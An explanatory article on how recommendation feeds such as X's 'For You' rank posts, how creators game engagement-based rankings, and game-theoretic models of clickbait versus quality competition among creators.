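# Gaming of recommendation systems, and why rankings decay under it

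## How a feed decides what to show

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order, from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Social media feeds, video sites and online shops use such systems, and search engines and review sites order their results in much the same way. A high position brings attention and often money, so the people who supply the items study how to raise their rank. Some make better items, while others turn to gaming, which is effort that raises a ranking score without raising quality to match, or at users' expense. Ranking decay occurs when gaming spreads and a high rank becomes weaker evidence of quality.

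Three parties have overlapping but different interests in those scores. The platform runs the system and makes its money from users' attention. Users want content that is worth their time. Creators, meaning anyone who supplies content, including publishers, sellers and automated channels, want an audience. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats the three as one coupled system, in which the platform's selection influences what users do and what creators make, and both of these affect what the platform selects next.

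Ideally, a platform would rank content by quality, meaning the features that leave users better off for having consumed it. Because it cannot measure quality, it ranks by a proxy, a measurable signal used in its place. The usual proxy is engagement, which includes clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and other recorded actions. Engagement is convenient because users produce it all day without being asked, it arrives within seconds, and it tracks the platform's income. Researchers have tried to optimise for slower outcomes, such as satisfaction or whether people keep coming back, but De Pasquale and colleagues explain that the data are sparse and the feedback comes late.

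X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 and added the working weights in August, so an outsider can trace how the feed handles a post almost step by step.

### From millions of posts to thirty-five

Suppose an amateur astronomer with 400 followers posts a photograph of a comet on X. A little later, a stranger who often likes posts about the night sky opens the app, and X assembles a feed for him. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts in the documentation to its code. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows. The stranger doesn't follow the astronomer, so Thunder doesn't supply the comet photo. The other component, Phoenix, searches the whole platform, so it can find the photo even if he has never heard of the astronomer. One neural network turns the viewer's past engagement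 into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and Phoenix retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's (those with the largest dot product).

The matching descends from an older technique, collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from the tastes of people with similar records. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate it with films. Peter likes three films. The system finds three other users who liked the same ones and looks up what else they enjoyed. All three liked *Forrest Gump* and two liked *Pulp Fiction*, so it recommends *Forrest Gump* first and *Pulp Fiction* second. The system needs no information about plots or actors. Later versions became dominant during the Netflix Prize era of 2006 to 2010, when researchers competed to predict film ratings. These versions give every user and every film a position along some 20 to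 100 learned dimensions, one of which might run from comedy to drama. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the user's coordinate by the film's on each dimension and adds up the results. Phoenix's retrieval step computes the same kind of sum for posts, using neural networks to work out the coordinates.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters remove duplicates, posts past an age limit, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts he has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a second, larger Phoenix model makes about sixty predictions, including how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The model scores many candidates together, but each can draw only on the viewer's history, so the predictions for the comet photo do not depend on the other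 posts in the pool.

A scoring step combines each post's predictions into a single number, and the 50 posts with the highest numbers go forward. A last check removes deleted posts and those labeled as spam, violence and the like. The check is stricter when the viewer does not follow the author, because hiding a harmless post from a stranger is a smaller loss than hiding it from a follower. The viewer receives 35 posts.

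### The weighted score

The scoring step is a weighted sum. For a viewer *u* and a post *p*,

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_i w_i \times P_i(u,p)$$

where *P*ᵢ is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action *i* on this post, and *w*ᵢ is the weight X has given to that action. The probabilities come out of a model trained on behaviour. The weights come from a configuration file, and somebody at X chose them. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the August values, among them these:

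| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Many readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to explain the mistake. Rare actions need large weights to have any noticeable effect on the score, and the predicted probability of a report is on average less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it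 (invented figures), the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

An example with invented figures shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of weights. The comet photo competes with a post arguing that public money for telescopes is a waste. The viewer is more likely to like the photo than the post, but more likely to reply to the post. A like has a weight of 1.

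| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.02 = **0.12** | 0.10 + 0.05 = **0.15** |
| Telescope argument | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.06 = **0.10** | 0.04 + 0.15 = **0.19** |

The photo ranks first with the lower reply weight and the argument ranks first with the higher one, though the posts and the viewer's taste are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 3, because the photo's advantage in likes (0.06) is three times the argument's advantage in replies (0.02). A negative signal can flip the order back. If the viewer also has a 0.2 per cent chance of tapping "not interested" on the argument, and that action weighs −30, the argument's score falls by 0.06 to 0.13, below the photo's again.

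X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. In the invented example with the lower reply weight, this alone would rank the photo below the argument, at 0.09 against 0.10, for a viewer who follows the argument's author but not the astronomer. When one author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent, the one after that 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. A further step spreads out similar posts. The final order therefore depends mostly, but not entirely, on predicted engagement.

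Platforms often change these weights. Twitter stored its weights apart from the rest of its code for this reason, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* When the company first published them, in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026 a like still counted for half a repost, but a reply counted for only five reposts. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the successive releases by a user named Mick, reports that the weight on "not interested" changed four times, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. The weight on a like rose to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty measured in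 likes shrank from about 86 to about 79.

None of the actions in the formula measures quality directly, and some are poor stand-ins for it. People reply to posts that please them and to posts that annoy them. As codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, points out, a quotation written to ridicule a post has the same positive weight as one written to praise it. Viewing time is an even less reliable sign of quality, because people stare at things they would never recommend. Narayanan thought it a good sign that Twitter's 2023 formula seemed to leave viewing time out. The August 2026 formula includes it. Each predicted second adds 0.004, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. X does ask some users directly, through a survey that can appear in the twelfth slot of the feed, but a survey covers only a small fraction of what anyone scrolls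 past.

### Trying a new post on a few people

The prediction for the comet photo is unreliable at first because nobody has reacted to it yet. If X showed only the posts with the best predictions, an unknown author's work might never get the reactions that would justify a better prediction. Platforms deal with this by showing new posts to a small audience first, then to more people if that audience responds.

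In X's August configuration, the trial was open to posts less than 24 hours old, with fewer than 1,000 impressions (single showings to a user), from authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. When X assembled a feed, it could raise one such post's score to about the level of the fifteenth or sixteenth slot, where some viewers would still see it but a poor post would do little harm. Antipov cautions that some settings varied between experimental groups, so not every newcomer got the same help. By early December, on Mick's reading, X had opened the trial to accounts with up to 50,000 followers, shortened it to the first two hours or 200 views, and limited it to viewers who read the post's language. Early likes help decide which eligible post gets the slot.

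The code also contains a more elaborate method, switched off by default in August, that treats each choice of post as a gamble. For each new post, the system keeps a range of plausible like rates, which narrows as more people see the post. It draws one value at random from each range and shows the post with the highest draw. A post that few people have seen therefore still gets shown sometimes, in case it is good, but less often if the results are disappointing.

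A post reaches more people through the ordinary scoring. If the first strangers who see the comet photo like it, the model uses those likes when it scores the photo for the next viewer. The predicted probabilities go up, and more people see the photo and can react to it in turn. Early reactions compound in this way, although codepointer found no bonus for fast likes in the January code.

Early likes from a small trial are weak evidence of a post's appeal. If 5 per cent of viewers would like a post in the long run, 200 views will produce 10 likes on average, but chance alone will often move the count by three in either direction. A trial of this size is therefore barely enough to distinguish the post from one with a true rate of 4 or 6 per cent. Ten extra likes from friends would double its apparent appeal. De Pasquale and colleagues remark in passing that the rewards of early engagement explain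 why people use click farms and bots to simulate it. Testing new posts this way also requires enough willing viewers, which becomes harder as the number of new posts grows.

### Today's ranking is tomorrow's training data

Every reaction in that trial becomes training data, and X continuously trains the production version of Phoenix on fresh engagement. But the data covers only the posts X chose to show. The retrained model chooses the next posts, and users' reactions to those become new training data, so small distortions can build up with each round.

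De Pasquale and colleagues sort the distortions by source. Exposure bias arises because people can engage only with what they see, so a missing like on the comet photo could mean that the viewer disliked it or that he never saw it. Position bias arises because items near the top get more attention whatever their merit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two photos are equally good and 5 per cent of the people who look at either one will like it. Of every 100 users, 90 look at the photo at the top of the feed and 20 look at the one far down. The log will show 4.5 likes per 100 users for the first and 1 per 100 for the second. A model trained on the log without correction would rate the first photo more than four times as appealing and put it on top again. Engineers who know how attention falls off down the page can correct for position bias, but they have much less information about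 a post that nobody saw.

The loop also makes it hard to predict a post's reach from its score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warned that this would not necessarily bring two to four times the audience. Reach builds up through repeated rounds of showing, reacting and scoring again, so the gain could be smaller or larger depending on the user and the tweet, and only Twitter could measure it.

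Posts that catch on early get more exposure and win their authors more followers, which makes it harder for newcomers to get noticed. Creators can see which posts spread, and they shift toward formats and topics that draw engagement, sometimes by being emotionally charged or sensational. The model then trains on users' reactions to the new posts.

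## What counts as gaming a ranking

A creator who studies a platform's weights can respond with better posts or with posts that merely score better, and engagement may rise equally in both cases. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate but not the thing it estimates. Its example is a program that judges people's health from their food purchases and their Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. A man who exercises and eats better raises both the estimate and his health, while one who buys carrots he never eats and straps the Fitbit to his dog raises only the estimate.

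Search researchers arrived at nearly the same definition. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, count as spam anything that boosts a page's rank "without improving the true value of a page". They explain an old scoring method that multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity across the collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its share is 0.2. If it appears on 4 of the collection's 40 pages, its rarity is 10, so the page scores 2 for that word. If the owner then adds "apple" six more times, the share rises to 12 in 36 and the score to about 3.3, but the page is no more useful.

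These definitions suggest a test for gaming, which is whether the effort would still raise the ranking if the platform could measure quality directly. Writing a clearer explanation would still raise it, but adding the word "apples" six more times would not.

The test is too strict on people who present good content well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) raised this objection to the Stanford definition, asking whether a company that adds a keyword to its page title is a spammer. A platform that could measure quality directly wouldn't need the keyword to identify the page's topic, so adding it wouldn't raise the score. But an accurate title misleads nobody, and it corrects a score that was too low. Efforts that fail the test should therefore be judged by whether they move the score closer to what a direct measurement would give, as good presentation does, or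 further away, as gaming does.

An attack with false data also fails the test, but it makes the platform's log inaccurate. When a misleading headline fools a reader, the log is still accurate, because the reader did click. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) describes attackers who submit invented evaluations to push some items up and others down, which researchers call shilling or profile injection. A platform can search for forged entries and delete them, but a misleading headline produces no forged entries, so the platform needs a better signal. Some cases are hard to classify. Bambauer and Zarsky separate altered conduct from altered input, but admit that the Fitbit on the dog could be either, since the dog really did take those steps.

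### Headlines, padding and rage-bait

Suppose 4 in 100 people would click on a careful article under a plain headline, and 10 in 100 click when the headline is sensational. If most of the six extra readers are glad they came, the headline has helped the article reach people who value it. If five of the six leave once they see what the article is about, the headline misled them, which is gaming even if the article is good. The click rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the headline is gaming the ranking.

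Search optimisation that makes a page easier to read is not gaming. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina think most professional optimisers are spammers, but they grant that some help authors write well-structured pages. They also mention a stricter definition, under which any change made solely because search engines exist is spam. Under that definition, a more readable page would count as spam because of its owner's motive, even though readers benefit whatever the motive was.

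Padding a video to lengthen watch time counts as gaming because the padding would lower the video's score on a direct measure of quality. Stretching a seven-minute answer to twelve minutes wastes five minutes for every viewer who watches to the end. Under the weight X used in August 2026, 300 extra seconds of predicted watch time would add 1.2 to a post's score, which is more than two likes predicted with certainty would add.

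Rage-bait is content made to provoke anger, because angry people reply and share. It is harder to classify when its audience enjoys it, since some people like being outraged by their opponents and come back for more every day. If quality means whatever people want at the moment, the creator is serving them well. If it means what leaves them better off, the answer depends on things engagement doesn't show, such as whether they would choose the same feed again after thinking about it. The test can't settle which view of quality is right, but it does apply to viewers who don't enjoy the anger. A post that rises on replies from people it merely upset, and then reaches more people like them, gains rank while serving them badly.

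### Real users acting together

Coordinated campaigns are harder to classify, because the accounts are real and often the feelings are too. In 2022, fans of the Brazilian singer Anitta organised on Spotify and helped give Brazil its first global chart-topper. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several such campaigns. A stream is ordinarily evidence that somebody wanted to hear the song, but when people stream a song to lift it up the chart, they show that they want it to rank. Those streams would not help the song's ranking if Spotify could measure enjoyment directly.

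Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies fans who reorder their own playlists so that the system recommends a song to strangers. It measures the effect as amplification, where 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data, and anything higher means that the fans have disproportionate influence. A group controlling as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data could noticeably raise the visibility of an underrepresented artist.

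Organised engagement isn't necessarily bad for other users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) simulated users who deliberately engage with niche content. Recommendations improved significantly for the minority who like such content, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. If a system underrates a song, organised fans may be correcting its score. Whether they are gaming the ranking depends on whether listeners outside the group end up with music they like better.

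Other groups try to push content down. De Toni and colleagues examined what happens when users coordinate to press "Not interested" in a type of feed that uses such complaints to guarantee that unwanted videos stay below a target share. The system estimates how likely each video is to draw a complaint and removes those above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using complaints from a sample of users and applies it to everyone. It fills the gaps with videos the viewer has already watched without complaint.

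Such a system is easy to disturb because so few people complain. On Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform that supplied the data, users complain about roughly one video in 50,000. If 1 per cent of users complain about 1 per cent of what they see, they produce one complaint per 10,000 videos shown to all users, about five times as many as everybody else combined. The measured rate of unwanted content jumps, and the filter tightens for all users. In the simulations, a group of this size (about 40 people) lowered the quality of other users' rankings by up to 20 per cent, on a standard measure of how near the top a list places the items a user wants. When the group complained about a tenth of what it saw, up to 80 per cent of other people's recommendations were repeats.

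These are worst cases, because the group must know the platform's internal risk scores to complain about the safest videos, which the filter removes last. When 0.2 per cent of users complained about a tenth of their videos, ranking quality fell by 10 per cent if they knew the risk scores, but by only about 2 per cent if they chose videos by like counts, which anyone can see.

The group's complaints about one category of video reduced its exposure no more than the same number of complaints scattered at random, because the cut-off depends on how many complaints there are, not on which videos they concern. This may not hold on an ordinary feed, because De Toni and colleagues kept the recommender fixed and recalculated only the cut-off. X's model keeps learning from "not interested" taps, so a campaign against one author could lower the score of that author's next post. In the system they tested,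 the researchers removed about 99 per cent of the repeats by giving each user a separate cut-off, so that nobody's complaints affected anyone else's feed.

Nobody in this study forges an account or tampers with data, but a person who presses "Not interested" on a video he has nothing against, to hide it from others, is still giving a false rating. If he does dislike the video, he is reporting his opinion, even if a friend suggested pressing the button.

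Some false signals serve a good cause. In 2016 more than a million people checked in on Facebook at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, after rumours that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. Bambauer and Zarsky count this as gaming, a term they use neutrally for behaviour with motives ranging from parasitic to noble.

### What the score leaves out

Whether creators improve their work or game the score depends partly on how the platform builds it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. An evaluator observes only certain features that the effort raises, not the effort itself, and combines those features into a score.

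Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. (The hours are for illustration, and each hour adds as much as the one before.) On either piece of work taken separately, dishonesty pays better. But let the test have weight *w* in the final grade and the homework 1 − *w*. An hour then earns

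$$\text{study: } 2w+2(1-w)=2 \qquad \text{cheat: } 3w \qquad \text{copy: } 3(1-w)$$

Studying gives the student the highest reward when *w* is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80 per cent, cheating gives a reward of 2.4, so the student cheats.

If cheating and copying instead add 5 points each per hour, one of them earns at least 2.5 points an hour whatever the weights, compared with 2 for studying, so no grading scheme will make the student put all his effort into studying. In general, this happens when cheating and copying together can match the results of studying in less time. To match one hour of study, the first student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so a grading scheme can make studying his best choice. The second needs only 2/5 of an hour of each, or 48 minutes in all, so he can always do better by dishonesty.

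Kleinberg and Raghavan also consider scoring rules that never lower a person's score for doing better on every feature. They prove that if any such rule can induce the effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum can too. Feeds such as X's already use weighted sums. If creators behave as the model assumes and every set of weights fails, the platform would need different signals, because a more complex formula built on the same ones would also fail.

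The line between improvement and gaming therefore depends on what the score omits. If the teacher drops homework from the grade, cheating on the test becomes the best strategy, even though studying still teaches the student just as much. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to a review site that ranks restaurants. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit and check in, but each payment raises only the review score or the check-in count, while better cooking raises both. Padding a video works because the score includes minutes watched but not boredom. If the platform also recorded whether viewers then looked for another video on the same question, a short, clear answer would do well on that signal and a padded one would not.

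Later models account for people's distance from a threshold and for the effects of time. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) considers people who must clear a threshold and can either improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate, which takes less effort but is risky. Those just below the threshold manipulate. People further away improve if the effort required is low enough, and nobody improves if it is very high. Feeds also have thresholds, such as the fifty places in X's final selection, so creators who narrowly miss one may be the most tempted to manipulate. In an extension by Harris and colleagues, which *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) summarises, improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming does not. This favours improvement over time, since a cook keeps the skills she learns but would have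 to keep buying reviews.

### Who is to blame for clickbait

Some people think the word "gaming" puts the blame in the wrong place. In *Quality vs Quantity*, the technology consultant Palmer (2019) wrote, "Using clickbait isn't gaming the system; it is the system." Platforms tune their feeds to keep people clicking, so a creator who writes enticing titles supplies what they reward. Palmer blames the values and policies that go into training the recommendation engine.

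*From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) uses a common definition of gaming: an attempt to get a better outcome than the system's design intended. Under this definition, it is hard to call clickbait gaming on a platform designed to maximize clicks. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, the paper separates three layers of proxy: the input data, the outcome the system predicts from that data, and the use of that outcome to represent an ideal that nobody can measure. On a feed, these would be past clicks, the predicted chance of a click, and the use of clicks to represent value to the user. With clickbait, the data and the prediction are accurate, and the fault lies in the platform's choice to treat clicks as a measure of value.

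Platforms also have an interest in what they count as gaming. According to Rutgers University, Petre and colleagues found that the rules on gaming reflect platforms' power and commercial interests more than any coherent idea of manipulation. They call this "platform paternalism". Search engines have to separate genuine participation from tactical imitations of it, and Gillespie (2017) considers that distinction implicitly political. Some companies sell help with their own systems. Sax and Wang give the examples of FICO, which charges consumers to see what moves their credit scores, and Tinder, which announced a paid coaching service for its dating app and later abandoned it.

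Palmer makes a good case about blame, but it doesn't show that clickbait isn't gaming. If gaming meant defying the platform's intentions, a video site could eliminate it by declaring watch time to be its goal, and viewers of padded videos would be no better off. If we judge gaming by what users gain, padding counts as gaming even when the platform rewards it. The platform's fault doesn't excuse the creator either, since other writers face the same ranking weights without lying in their headlines. Palmer also says that the recommendation engine "will always give us what we want most", which is true only if people want everything they click on.

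He is closer to right on the practical question. If tricks can raise the signals with little enough effort, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result implies that reweighting those signals cannot bring back purely honest effort. Condemning creators doesn't remove the incentive to use tricks, and platforms punish some creators by mistake.

### Content, signals and accounts

Tactics can be grouped by what they manipulate, which also determines how much of the platform's data is still genuine.

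| Target | Typical tactics | What is still genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Keyword stuffing, padding, misleading headlines | The users and their reactions |
| Engagement signals | Streaming to lift a chart position, organised "Not interested" presses, paid likes | The users, but not the opinions their actions imply |
| Accounts | Networks of fake accounts that rate, follow or click | Neither the users nor their opinions |

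Hired crowds belong in the middle row, although they are easily confused with fake accounts. De Toni and colleagues cite research that put the price of engagement from 100 real people at $0.80 to $3.00. Platforms find these people harder to detect than bots because they have ordinary accounts and histories.

A campaign can use more than one kind of tactic, and some of its parts may be harmless in themselves. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe the "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix manuals, with hidden links to a spam site. People link to the manuals because they are useful, and the hidden links pass part of the resulting rank to a site those people did not mean to recommend.

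## Why creators who compete for engagement supply both quality and tricks

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student's grade doesn't depend on anyone else's work. Creators compete for limited places in a feed, so the reward for a better video or a more misleading title depends on what their rivals have made. Their audience can also leave, whereas a teacher has to mark whatever the students hand in.

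*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this competition. Tricks raise engagement for less effort than quality does, but users in the model refuse an item if its tricks outweigh its quality. A creator who wants to use more tricks therefore has to add more quality, so creators supply both.

### The rules of the contest

The game has a platform, an audience and two or more creators, and it runs in four steps.

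1. Each creator makes one item, choosing how much quality and how many tricks to put into it without seeing what the others choose.
2. A random user opens the platform.
3. The platform rules out every item that would leave this user worse off. From the rest it shows the one with the highest engagement, and it breaks ties at random.
4. The user consumes the item if its net benefit is zero or more, and otherwise does something else.

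A creator receives a reward of 1 if the platform shows their item. Win or lose, creators cannot get back the effort they put in, such as the weeks a film-maker spends on a video that nobody watches. Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction. The platform knows how much each user would benefit from each item, while the creators know only how tastes vary across the audience.

In the simplest version, an item has an amount *q* of quality and an amount *k* of tricks, and

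$$\text{engagement}=q+k \qquad \text{cost}=q+g\,k \qquad \text{user benefit}=q-\frac{k}{t}+a$$

A unit of engagement costs a creator 1 if he gets it through quality and *g*, the gaming cost, if he gets it through tricks, where *g* is at least 0 and less than 1. The higher the user's tolerance *t*, the less a trick bothers her. The baseline *a* is what she gains from an item made without effort, compared with the next best use of her time.

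Immorlica and colleagues illustrate this version with Twitter, whose score counted retweets with and without comments together. A writer could earn retweets without comments by checking his facts, which might take hours, or provoke retweets with comments by changing a few words to make the tweet more offensive. Quality in the model means only the effort that benefits users, so a high-quality item can still leave them worse off if it contains enough tricks.

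### Two creators and identical users

Suppose there are two creators, every user has a tolerance of 1, and the baseline is 0. A user accepts an item only if it has at least as much quality as tricks. A creator who has produced 0.3 of quality can add up to 0.3 of tricks, and he adds the full amount because tricks are the less expensive way to raise engagement. Every item therefore contains equal amounts of quality and tricks, and the creators only have to decide how much to spend.

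Neither creator can settle on a fixed amount to spend. If one always spends 0.4, the other can win every time by spending 0.41, which gives the first a reason to spend 0.42. This can continue up to 1, where the reward only just covers the cost. A creator who expects to lose at that level is better off spending nothing, but then his rival can win by spending almost nothing, and the two start outspending each other again.

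In equilibrium, each creator picks his spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. A creator who spends *x* against such a rival wins with probability *x*, so his expected profit is *x* − *x* = 0 whatever he spends, and neither creator can gain by changing his behaviour. Real creators don't choose at random, but like those in the model, they must decide how hard to work without knowing how hard their rivals are working.

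Each unit of quality comes with a unit of tricks, so the pair costs 1 + *g*. Quality is therefore uniform between 0 and 1/(1 + *g*). The platform shows the better of the two items, and the higher of two random draws lies, on average, two thirds of the way up the range:

$$\text{winner's expected quality}=\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{1+g}$$

The winner's expected quality is 0.67 if tricks take no effort and 0.44 if *g* is 0.5. If the platform could observe quality and rank by it, creators would put no effort into tricks, quality would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the winner's expected quality would again be 0.67. Ranking by engagement gives the same result when tricks take no effort because creators still put all their effort into quality, but when *g* is 0.5, they put a third of it into tricks.

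More competition does not raise the winner's quality. When tricks take no effort, the equilibrium formula puts the winner's quality at 0.67 with two creators and 0.53 with ten. Each of the ten has a smaller chance of winning, so most of them put in very little effort.

The paper shows more generally that if all users have the same tolerance and tricks take effort or money, then in any equilibrium an item with more tricks has at least as much quality. A sensational headline therefore doesn't mean that the writer put less work into the article. If users differ in tolerance, this holds only among items aimed at the same group of users. An item for tolerant users can have more tricks and less quality than an item for intolerant ones.

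If all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is above −1, the average quality that users consume falls steadily as the gaming cost rises. It is lower than under quality ranking unless that cost is zero.

### Higher quality with no benefit to users

Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform could raise the quality people consume by making tricks easier to produce, for example by publishing its ranking rules. But users may be no better off if the extra quality comes with tricks that cancel its benefit. In the example above, the user's benefit is zero no matter how easy tricks are to produce, because creators always add as many as she will tolerate.

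The difference is clearer if the baseline is 1 instead of 0, so that even an item made without effort is worth having. The table gives the expected values for the item the platform shows, with two creators and a tolerance of 1. These values are calculated here from the paper's equilibrium formulas.

| Ranking by | Gaming cost | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
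| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a baseline of 1, a creator can add one unit of tricks before he needs any quality to make up for them. When tricks take no effort, both creators add that unit at once, which uses up everything the user would have gained. They then compete by adding quality and tricks in equal amounts, so the user still gains nothing. When *g* is 0.5, even the first unit of tricks takes some effort. A creator who happens to put in little effort stops before he has used up the baseline, and the user keeps a small part of it.

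Raising the gaming cost from 0 to 0.5 therefore cuts quality by about four fifths but leaves the user slightly better off. When users are identical and the baseline is positive, the user's benefit is always zero at a gaming cost of zero and always positive at any higher cost. The theorem about quality is correct, but it is not a reason for a platform that aims to benefit users to lower the gaming cost.

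The last row of the table illustrates the paper's result that, if users are identical and the baseline is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than a platform that picks at random among acceptable items. Under random choice, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make no effort and the user gets the full baseline.

This result depends on how much effortless content is worth. A friend's holiday snapshot takes no work and may well be worth seeing, so competition for engagement could spoil a feed of such posts. If effortless content is worth nothing or less, as with a repair tutorial that nobody worked on, users get exactly zero value under both engagement ranking and random choice. Random choice also gives creators no reason to do more than the minimum. Ranking by quality would serve users better than either system if a platform could measure quality.

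### Users who tolerate different amounts

When users are identical, ranking by engagement always produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, but it can produce less when users differ.

Suppose the audience consists of ten equal groups with widely spaced tolerances, tricks are free and the baseline is 1. An item for an intolerant group is also acceptable to more tolerant groups, but it tends to lose them to items with more tricks. A creator can therefore count on winning only about a tenth of the audience, so it isn't worth putting more than about a tenth of the reward into quality. Average quality is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking, where items contain no tricks and one item can win everybody. With *N* groups the upper bound is 1/*N*, so when tricks are free, good quality is guaranteed only if users are alike.

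Low-quality items can still get high engagement, since very tolerant users would accept items that contain little besides tricks. Immorlica and colleagues therefore chose tolerances that are far enough apart to divide the audience but low enough to limit the tricks, ranging from almost 0 to about 1.7. As the number of groups grows, engagement in their model is at most about 0.62 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. The gap is small, and they constructed the case to produce it. The example proves that ranking for engagement can reduce engagement, but not that this happens on real platforms.

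Differences among users can also benefit them. An example involving watch time shows this, using a model from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) in which a viewer has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, he may go straight on to the next on impulse. If he doesn't, he considers whether he still wants to watch. He also decides in advance whether to open the app, taking his impulsiveness into account.

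In an invented example, a viewer's visit includes five videos he is glad to watch. Each is worth 1.5 to him, and what he would otherwise do with the time is worth 1, so he gains 0.5 per video, or 2.5 in all. For each further video he watches on impulse, he loses 1, the value of what he could have been doing.

| Impulse videos per visit | Videos watched | Net benefit | Does he open the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
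| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 if he came | −0.5 | No |

A platform that measured only viewing would see an apparent improvement, from six videos to seven, and then no viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Immorlica and colleagues treat worthwhile content as quality and the pull of the next video as the trick. They consider two creators, tricks that take no effort, and two kinds of viewer. The first kind barely prefers the platform to other uses of their time, and the second gets more value from each worthwhile video. If the second kind gets 13 per cent more value, the bounds in their proof imply that ranking by engagement gives users at least 12 per cent more total benefit than choosing videos at random. If the second kind gets at least 50 per cent more, ranking by engagement gives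 users at most three eighths of the total benefit of random choice.

Creators cannot always tailor their tricks to one viewer. When two viewers have nearly the same tolerance for tricks, many items have enough quality to satisfy the less tolerant one. The more tolerant viewer gets the same quality and minds the tricks less, so she keeps some benefit. When their tolerance differs widely, creators make separate items for her and add enough tricks to cancel that benefit. Mixed audiences can therefore be better or worse off than with random recommendations, and the paper doesn't establish which case is typical.

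### Other models of creator competition

Creators also earn more when users differ. In the two-creator example, competition reduces their expected profit to zero if all users are identical. When tricks are free and users form two groups that are far enough apart, each creator keeps an average of 0.25 out of a total reward of 1. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) had already found that producers can profit by specialising in different genres, which reduces the competition between them.

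Earlier models were mostly about what kind of content creators would make, and did not include the choice to use tricks. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) looked for a way to divide exposure so that creators settle on their content instead of endlessly changing it in response to one another. They called their solution the Shapley mediator.

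In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) studied creators who adapt their content to systems that, like X's Phoenix, match users and items by lists of numbers. They computed what content these creators would settle on, and suggested that platforms do the same before releasing an algorithm to see what it would encourage. In tests on data from the film site MovieLens and the music site LastFM, the diversity of content depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored.

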